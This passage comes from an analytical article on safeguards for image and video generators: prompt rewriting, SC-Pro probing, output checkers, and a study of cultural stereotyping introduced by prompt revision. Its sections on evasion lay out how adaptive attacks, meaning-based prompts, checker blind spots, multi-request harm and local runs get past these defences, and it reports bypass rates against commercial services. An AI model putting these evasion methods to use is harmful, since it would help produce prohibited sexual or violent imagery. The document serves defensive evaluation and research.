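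Their test used 280 attack prompts in 14 categories, including pornography, violence, political content and copyright, with GPT-4o as the judge. The attack success rate fell from 52.9 to 17.2 per cent on the open model Open-Sora. On the commercial services, it fell from 31.3 to 14.7 per cent for Pika, from 28.7 to 14.2 per cent for Luma and from 75.5 to 9.1 per cent for Kling.

These results reflect both T2VShield's rewriter and its output checker. Three simpler output checkers, used without rewriting, left attack success on Open-Sora between 41.9 and 48.5 per cent. This suggests that rewriting accounts for much of the reduction in attack success, but T2VShield's checker is also more thorough than those three.

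For harmless prompts, Liang and colleagues used the CLIP score and the Fréchet video distance, which applies FID's method to video features. On 300 captions, Open-Sora's video distance changed only from 639.1 to 634.5, and its CLIP score, here not multiplied by 100, from 0.158 to 0.163. The same measures detected severe damage in another experiment. Retraining the open model CogVideoX to answer harmful prompts with a warning video stopped every attack, but on harmless prompts the video distance rose from 474.6 to 1,268 and the CLIP score halved. The measures can therefore rule out a general collapse in quality, but they would probably not show that a character's uniform or nationality had changed.

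PromptSan, VALOR, DiSCO and T2VShield can't be ranked by their safety results, because the tests used different prompts, generators and definitions of success. The scores for harmless pictures aren't comparable between papers either. With no defence and captions from the same collection, Stable Diffusion v1.4 has a CLIP score of 24.65 in the VALOR paper and 26.5 in the DiSCO paper. That difference is larger than the drop in score DiSCO caused in any system its developers tested.

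### When a service rewrites every prompt

Commercial image services already rewrite prompts on a large scale, mostly for reasons other than stopping jailbreaks. A language model expands, translates or edits the user's text before the generator receives it. Users usually can't turn this off. Developers can see the revised text through an API, but website users can't.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines how this step affects harmless requests. The researchers wrote 280 English prompts about everyday subjects, such as a living room. They then made 31 versions of each for particular places, translated into a local language where necessary, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. Including the originals, they submitted 8,960 prompts in 15 languages to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and collected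 the revised prompts.

One measure, the markedness score, shows how far naming a place changes the revised text:

markedness = 1 − cos(revised prompt without a place, revised prompt with a place)

The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, up to 0.47. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland may well differ from one in Texas. Translation may also contribute, because the American and British prompts stayed in English.

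A second measure, the flattening score, is better evidence of stereotyping. It averages the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place and the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic settings scored highest, with at least one of the ten words added to 77 to 96 per cent of their prompts, whatever the subject. The revisers added snow, pine and birch to prompts about Finland, even for scenes of politics or advertising. They added chalets and fondue for Switzerland, pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and cactuses for Mexico.

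To test whether these words changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's revisions for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, two open models that do not revise prompts. They kept all other settings the same, and a vision-language model described the pictures. The revised prompts raised the average flattening score of the descriptions from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 on FLUX.2-dev. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with the revised prompts, as did pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom.

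Since only the prompt differed, the revision step must have caused the increase. The main causal test covered only English prompts, but a smaller follow-up on Switzerland also found that revision had an effect beyond that of translation. Revision is not the only cause of stereotyped pictures, since the open models drew bindis and dhotis for India even from the original prompts. *SoS* (2026), a study of multilingual image generation, found that image models often draw snowy forests when the prompt is in Finnish. One version of Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68 per cent of its pictures from Finnish prompts.

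The audit shows that a language model can add unrequested content to harmless prompts. The usual quality measures would probably miss this, because a picture of a Finnish living room with snow outside the window can look realistic and match "a living room in Finland" very well. The audit contains no jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't measure how well rewriting stops them. It also doesn't show that VALOR or T2VShield adds stereotypes.

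A defence that rewrites only flagged prompts would affect fewer people than a service that revises everything, but its errors could affect some users more than others. In the audit, DALL-E 3 refused 152 of the 8,960 prompts even after repeated attempts, and GPT-Image refused 105. A disproportionate share of the refusals were for political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian settings. If a safety rewriter used a similar filter to decide which prompts to change, users asking about those places would more often receive pictures made from altered prompts.

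A service could at least show users the revised text, so they could see what it added or removed. Outside researchers need the same access. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system, but the company withdrew access to its revised prompts.

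## When can these defences be evaded?

Probing and prompt rewriting can fail under five conditions:

- An attacker plans for the random changes and finds a prompt that usually survives them.
- The harm lies in the prompt's meaning, so similar prompts are equally harmful and pass equally easily.
- The safety checker does not recognise the kind of content.
- The harm appears only when someone combines the results of several requests.
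- Someone runs the generator on their own computer and switches the defence off.

### When the attacker plans for the randomness

An ordinary attack on a picture checker looks for a prompt whose picture passes. An adaptive attack on SC-Pro looks for a prompt whose pictures pass on average across the random changes. Park and colleagues tested such attacks in an appendix to the May version, using a general method called expectation over transformation. The attacker tries to raise

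E[C(M(z, p + noise))]

where C is the checker's verdict, as before, and E is the average over the noise. SC-Pro's safe share estimates the same average from 16 probes, so the attacker is working directly on the number that decides whether a request passes.

To calculate the average, the attacker needs the generator and the checker, or close copies of them. They also need to know which input SC-Pro changes and roughly how strong the noise is. All of this is available for Stable Diffusion with a published defence, but a closed service would keep much of it secret.

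The table gives the bypass rates. The attacks on text prompts use SneakyPrompt, and those on image editing use MMA-Diffusion.

| Attack | Checker alone | SC-Pro, spherical | SC-Pro, circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary | 67.33% | 18.33% | 22.50% |
| Text, planned for spherical probing | 93.14% | 59.80% | 53.90% |
| Text, planned for circular probing | 85.00% | 38.30% | 51.67% |
| Editing, ordinary | 80.33% | 24.59% | 8.20% |
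| Editing, planned for spherical probing | 6.56% | 1.64% | 1.64% |
| Editing, planned for circular probing | 40.98% | 13.11% | 13.11% |

When attackers using text prompts planned for spherical probing, their bypass rate against SC-Pro more than tripled, to 59.80 per cent. That is not far below the 67.33 per cent of ordinary attacks that pass the checker alone. SC-Pro still helped, since 93.14 per cent of the planned attacks would have passed without it, but Park and colleagues' conclusion that it still performs effectively is generous for text prompts.

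The appendix appears to have used the January thresholds, judging by the rates for ordinary attacks. At that setting, 87.3 per cent of harmless prompts passed spherical probing, so the gap between the pass rates for harmless prompts and attacks shrank from 69 percentage points to about 28. The threshold was already at its strictest, so the operator can do little in response.

Switching to the other probe pattern would not have helped much either. Prompts planned for spherical probing passed circular probing slightly more often than those planned for circular probing.

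The low rates for image editing are weak evidence for the defence, because the adaptive attack rarely worked even without it. When the attacker planned for spherical probing, only 4 of the 61 pictures got past the checker alone, compared with 49 for the ordinary attack, so SC-Pro had very few left to stop. Park and colleagues say the adaptive attack is hard to converge, meaning that the search often fails to settle on a working input. A better search might succeed.

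They also point out that the text attack took seven days on a V100 processor to find 200 prompts, or about 50 minutes per prompt. This would discourage a casual user, but not someone with a few processors and some patience. The attacker also has to find a prompt only once and can then reuse it, whereas the operator has to generate 16 pictures for every request that passes.

The test may understate or overstate the true risk. It used only one adapted attack on text prompts, and other methods might work better. But a search for prompts that pass reliably may favour ones that produce milder pictures, which would still count as bypasses, and Park and colleagues report no human review of the results.

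The number of prompts is also unclear. The percentages for the attack designed to evade spherical probing don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 200, but they fit 102 prompts almost exactly. With 102 prompts, the true bypass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 69 per cent.

### What fresh randomness can and cannot do

Park and colleagues argue that randomness makes SC-Pro hard to neutralise through repeated queries. This is true for an attacker who can learn only from the live service. If the defence always gave the same verdict on the same prompt, one submission would show whether the prompt worked. With fresh noise each time, the attacker learns little from one verdict about how often the prompt passes. To distinguish a prompt that passes 30 per cent of the time from one that passes 40 per cent, the attacker would need to submit each about 350 times, and that many suspicious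 requests could get an account suspended.

An attacker with a copy of the system can average over as many random changes as they like on their own computer. The service will make different random changes, but it draws them from the same distribution, so a prompt that usually evades the defence on the copy should usually evade it on the service too.

Because the noise is fresh each time, a prompt that fails once may also pass when resubmitted. If every adaptive prompt had a 59.8 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, about 93 per cent would pass within three attempts. The service could reuse the same noise and latent for repeated prompts, but then a prompt that passed once would always pass, and even a trivial change of wording would produce a new draw.

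An attack trained on a copy of a service transfers better the more closely the copy matches the service. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) trained two existing attack methods against an open generator whose output filter had a lenient threshold. The methods then succeeded for 8.3 and 13.0 per cent of pictures. With the same generator but a strict threshold, both rates fell to zero. Training directly against the strict filter also failed, because successes were too rare for the methods to learn from.

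Their experiment did not involve probing, but SC-Pro may hinder a search in the same way by making successes rare. This would fit the trouble Park and colleagues had getting their adaptive attacks to converge. It also gives operators a reason to keep their settings secret, although this protects them only until someone guesses or measures the settings.

An attacker can also adapt to a rewriter by looking for wording that remains harmful after the rewrite. The main safety tests of PromptSan and VALOR used existing collections of prompts, so they provide little evidence of how well either method resists such an attacker.

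### When the harm lies in the meaning

Meaning-based jailbreaks may lack the fragility that probing relies on, because small changes leave the scene much the same.

Probing fails when the pictures are consistently harmful and the checker consistently misses them. Ordinary wording alone does not defeat it, since SC-Pro stopped most of the I2P prompts when it used a nudity checker.

*JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, offers evidence on how often attacks in ordinary language succeed. It tested five attack methods on 400 requests for prohibited content. The language model GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, and MHSC checked the pictures. GPT-4o then judged whether the pictures that passed were harmful, and people verified the results.

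| Attack | Wording | Stable Diffusion v1.5: passed | Verified harmful | FLUX.1-dev: passed | Verified harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Optimised | 7.00% | 6.75% | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Optimised | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.25% | 4.25% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Optimised | 0.50% | 0% | 0.75% | 0.50% |
| PGJ | Ordinary language | 51.75% | 5.50% | 50.75% | 2.75% |
| DACA | Ordinary language | 57.00% | 8.00% | 54.00% | 4.50% |

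PGJ and DACA use language models to write readable prompts. Their prompts passed the checks at least six times as often as SneakyPrompt's, but produced verified harmful pictures at a similar or lower rate. Most of them apparently lost the harmful content along with the suspicious wording. Bypass rates alone would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger of these attacks.

Oddly worded attacks may be detectable with less computation than probing requires. In the same benchmark, a small text classifier based on DistilBERT caught 98.2 per cent of MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts and flagged 2.2 per cent of harmless prompts, taking about 17 milliseconds per prompt. In its own tests, SC-Pro stopped about 97 per cent of MMA-Diffusion attacks but refused 11 per cent of harmless prompts. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough. If a fast text filter removes most of the oddly worded attacks,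 many of those that reach the generator will be in ordinary language, where random changes are likely to help least.

Text filters have the opposite weakness. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found that MMA-Diffusion often got past a list of forbidden words because its invented words were not on the list. MMA-Diffusion was the least successful attack against a classifier that responds to meaning. Attacks written by language models got past that classifier more often, partly because they used metaphor.

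Rewriting prompts can reduce the harm without eliminating it. According to XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, Google's Nano Banana Pro rewrites prompts to produce safer pictures, while Seedream 4.5 mainly blocks requests. Under PGJ and another attack, GenBreak, the worst-case share of safe results was 54.00 per cent for Nano Banana Pro and 19.67 per cent for Seedream. The two systems differ in other ways, so rewriting may not account for the whole gap.

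### When the checker does not recognise the content

If a checker flags a kind of harmful picture no more often than it flags harmless ones, probing can't correct this blind spot.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* shows how much these blind spots can differ. It added several filters to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and measured how many risky prompts still produced at least one risky picture in two attempts. The table compares Q16 with a picture filter designed to detect sexual content.

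| Category | No filter | Sexual-content filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 17.2% | 83.4% |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 81.6% | 36.5% |
| Blood | 67.6% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
| Terrifying content | 85.2% | 83.7% | 25.0% |
| Drug crime | 74.1% | 72.6% | 24.7% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 91.2% | 75.7% |

The sexual-content filter stopped most pornography but almost nothing else. Q16 did much better on violence and drugs but missed most pornography. Neither worked well on logos, which the benchmark includes because they may infringe trademarks.

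SC-Pro was weak on sexual content when it used Q16 as its checker, because Q16 itself was weak there. In the May version of the paper by Park and colleagues, 74.50 per cent of the sexual I2P prompts passed spherical probing with Q16, compared with 12.33 per cent with the built-in checker. Both tests used the same generator and prompts, so the difference came from the checker.

Jin and colleagues tested a wider range of checkers on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless AI-generated pictures. The first two columns of figures in the table show their results. The last two show the calculated results if each checker made 16 independent judgements and a single flag blocked the request.

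| Checker | Harmful pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged | Harmful requests blocked, 16 checks | Harmless requests blocked, 16 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | over 99% | 65% |
| MHSC | 53.5% | 4.2% | over 99% | 50% |
| Azure | 21.4% | 0.12% | 98% | 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.3% | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | over 99% | 38% |

If the judgements were independent, Azure would be the best choice for probing, even though it misses nearly four in five harmful pictures, because it makes so few false flags that repeating the check 16 times would add few. But if it misses the same kinds of picture every time, the 16 checks might still catch only 21 per cent of harmful pictures. An operator therefore needs to know a checker's miss rate for each kind of picture as well as its average over all categories.

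Detectors can also miss harmful pictures from newer generators. Kharlapenko and colleagues had people label about 1,300 pictures from their tests of commercial and other generators. Q16 flagged 57 per cent of the confirmed nudity from DALL-E 3, but only 19 per cent from GPT-Image-2 and 9 per cent from Nano Banana 2. NudeNet, which DiSCO relies on, flagged between 5 and 24 per cent of the nudity from these three generators. Given detailed criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 70 to 91 per cent, but only 51 to 68 per cent of the pictures it flagged in the nudity tests were real violations.

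Rewriters that first check the text miss some kinds of harmful prompts. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 70 per cent of sexual prompts but only 12 per cent of prompts about illegal activities and 5 per cent of those about copyrighted material. A rewriter that relied on it would leave most prompts in the last two categories unchanged.

Combining filters covers more categories. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a combination of two text filters and two picture filters cut the average share of successful risky prompts from 79.0 to 8.9 per cent. Most of this reduction came from a list of forbidden words, which alone cut the share to 11.9 per cent. The researchers wrote that list specifically for the benchmark's categories, so an ordinary list would probably do worse. The simple word filter that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 16 per cent of harmful prompts. Each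 additional picture filter also adds false flags.

A second safeguard may add less than expected if both fail on the same requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares the standard mode with a "thinking" mode trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones. On prompts designed to break the rules, 22.0 per cent of pictures were violations in standard mode and 6.7 per cent in thinking mode. But the text and picture checks together caught 96.1 per cent of the violations in standard mode and only 87.5 per cent in thinking mode. Undetected violations therefore made up almost the same share of all pictures, 0.87 per cent in standard mode and 0.84 per cent in thinking mode. Turning harmful requests into safe ones seems to have prevented mainly violations that the checks would have caught anyway.

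### When the harm is spread over several requests

SC-Pro checks each request separately. Suppose someone asks for the panels of a comic strip one at a time, and the strip is hateful only when the panels are read together. Every probe of every panel may be acceptable, so the checker would correctly pass them all. More probes or a more accurate picture checker would not help, because no single picture is hateful.

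A rewriter that receives one prompt at a time has the same limitation. It can't remove a meaning that depends on another request.

If a user edits an image in several small steps on the same service, the checker can still examine the result of each step, including the last. The service can't check the final image if the user downloads the pieces and combines them elsewhere.

A defence against this has to consider a user's history as well as the current request. OpenAI describes such a system for biological risks in ChatGPT Images 2.0. Automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing patterns of misuse, and OpenAI sometimes suspends the accounts involved. This kind of review requires the service to keep records of users' requests, and it may detect the harm only after the user has the pictures.

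There seem to be no published tests of SC-Pro on requests of this kind. JailbreakDiffBench and T2I-RiskyPrompt don't cover such requests, because both score prompts one at a time.

### When someone runs the model locally

SC-Pro leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so someone who downloads an open model can run it without probing. They can also skip a prompt rewriter or an external safety checker for the same reason.

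Attackers who evade these defences can get whatever the model can produce. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested eight open models without filters, and between 77 and 92 per cent of its risky prompts succeeded. The rates for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used those two models to remove prompts that didn't work.

Retraining offers more protection here because the change stays in the model's weights. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the retraining method TRCE reduced the share of pornographic prompts that worked from 97.6 to 3.2 per cent, with only a small fall in the CLIP score. It was weaker on illegal activities, where 40.1 per cent of prompts still worked.

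Retraining isn't permanent either, because anyone with the weights can train the model again. People already share language models changed in this way. For example, Kharlapenko and colleagues used a public version of Qwen3-32B from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse.

Probing can protect a hosted service, but not an open model that people run themselves. If the service uses an open model, someone determined to make a forbidden picture may find it easier to run that model at home than to evade the probes. The defence can still keep such pictures off the service.

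### Commercial generators in 2026

Tests in 2026 showed that people could still evade the safeguards of major commercial services. In June, Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) summarised a BBC report on work by the British security company Mindgard. A harmless-looking prompt that specified no subject made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised pictures. Mindgard had told OpenAI in May, but the first fix was easy to bypass. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers found that further small changes to the prompt still worked.

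OpenAI's fixes evidently didn't cover all the prompts that caused the problem. This is discouraging for any defence that relies on small changes to expose an attack. But the researchers chose their changes deliberately, so random ones might not have worked as often.

The second set of tests came from White Circle, the company behind *RISE*. Its automated attack counted as successful if at least one of three pictures from a prompt broke the rules on nudity. According to EURweb, which cites Startup Fortune, the success rates were:

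| Generator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |

The paper itself confirms a rate of up to 13 per cent, based on results that people checked. White Circle later tested Nano Banana 2.1 and the new OpenAI model. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* also reports that both were clearly easier to bypass than their predecessors, but it gives no percentages, so the exact figures for the two newest models are second-hand.

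The rates don't describe what ordinary users would see, because White Circle was searching for prompts that work. Each rate also combines three attempts at each prompt, so if the attempts were independent, 20.7 per cent per prompt would mean about 7.4 per cent per picture. White Circle has suggested that more capable models may follow unusual instructions better, or that developers put capability ahead of safety, but it has no proof of either.

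Older attacks did much worse. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried SneakyPrompt on DALL-E 3, none of its prompts produced a picture that people confirmed as a violation. SC-Pro did well against SneakyPrompt, but at least one major commercial service already resisted that attack.

Mindgard's and White Circle's tests are not known to have involved probing. OpenAI lists checks on the prompt, any supplied pictures and the finished picture, but does not mention generating extra pictures from changed inputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says the newer version's safeguards have the same basis.
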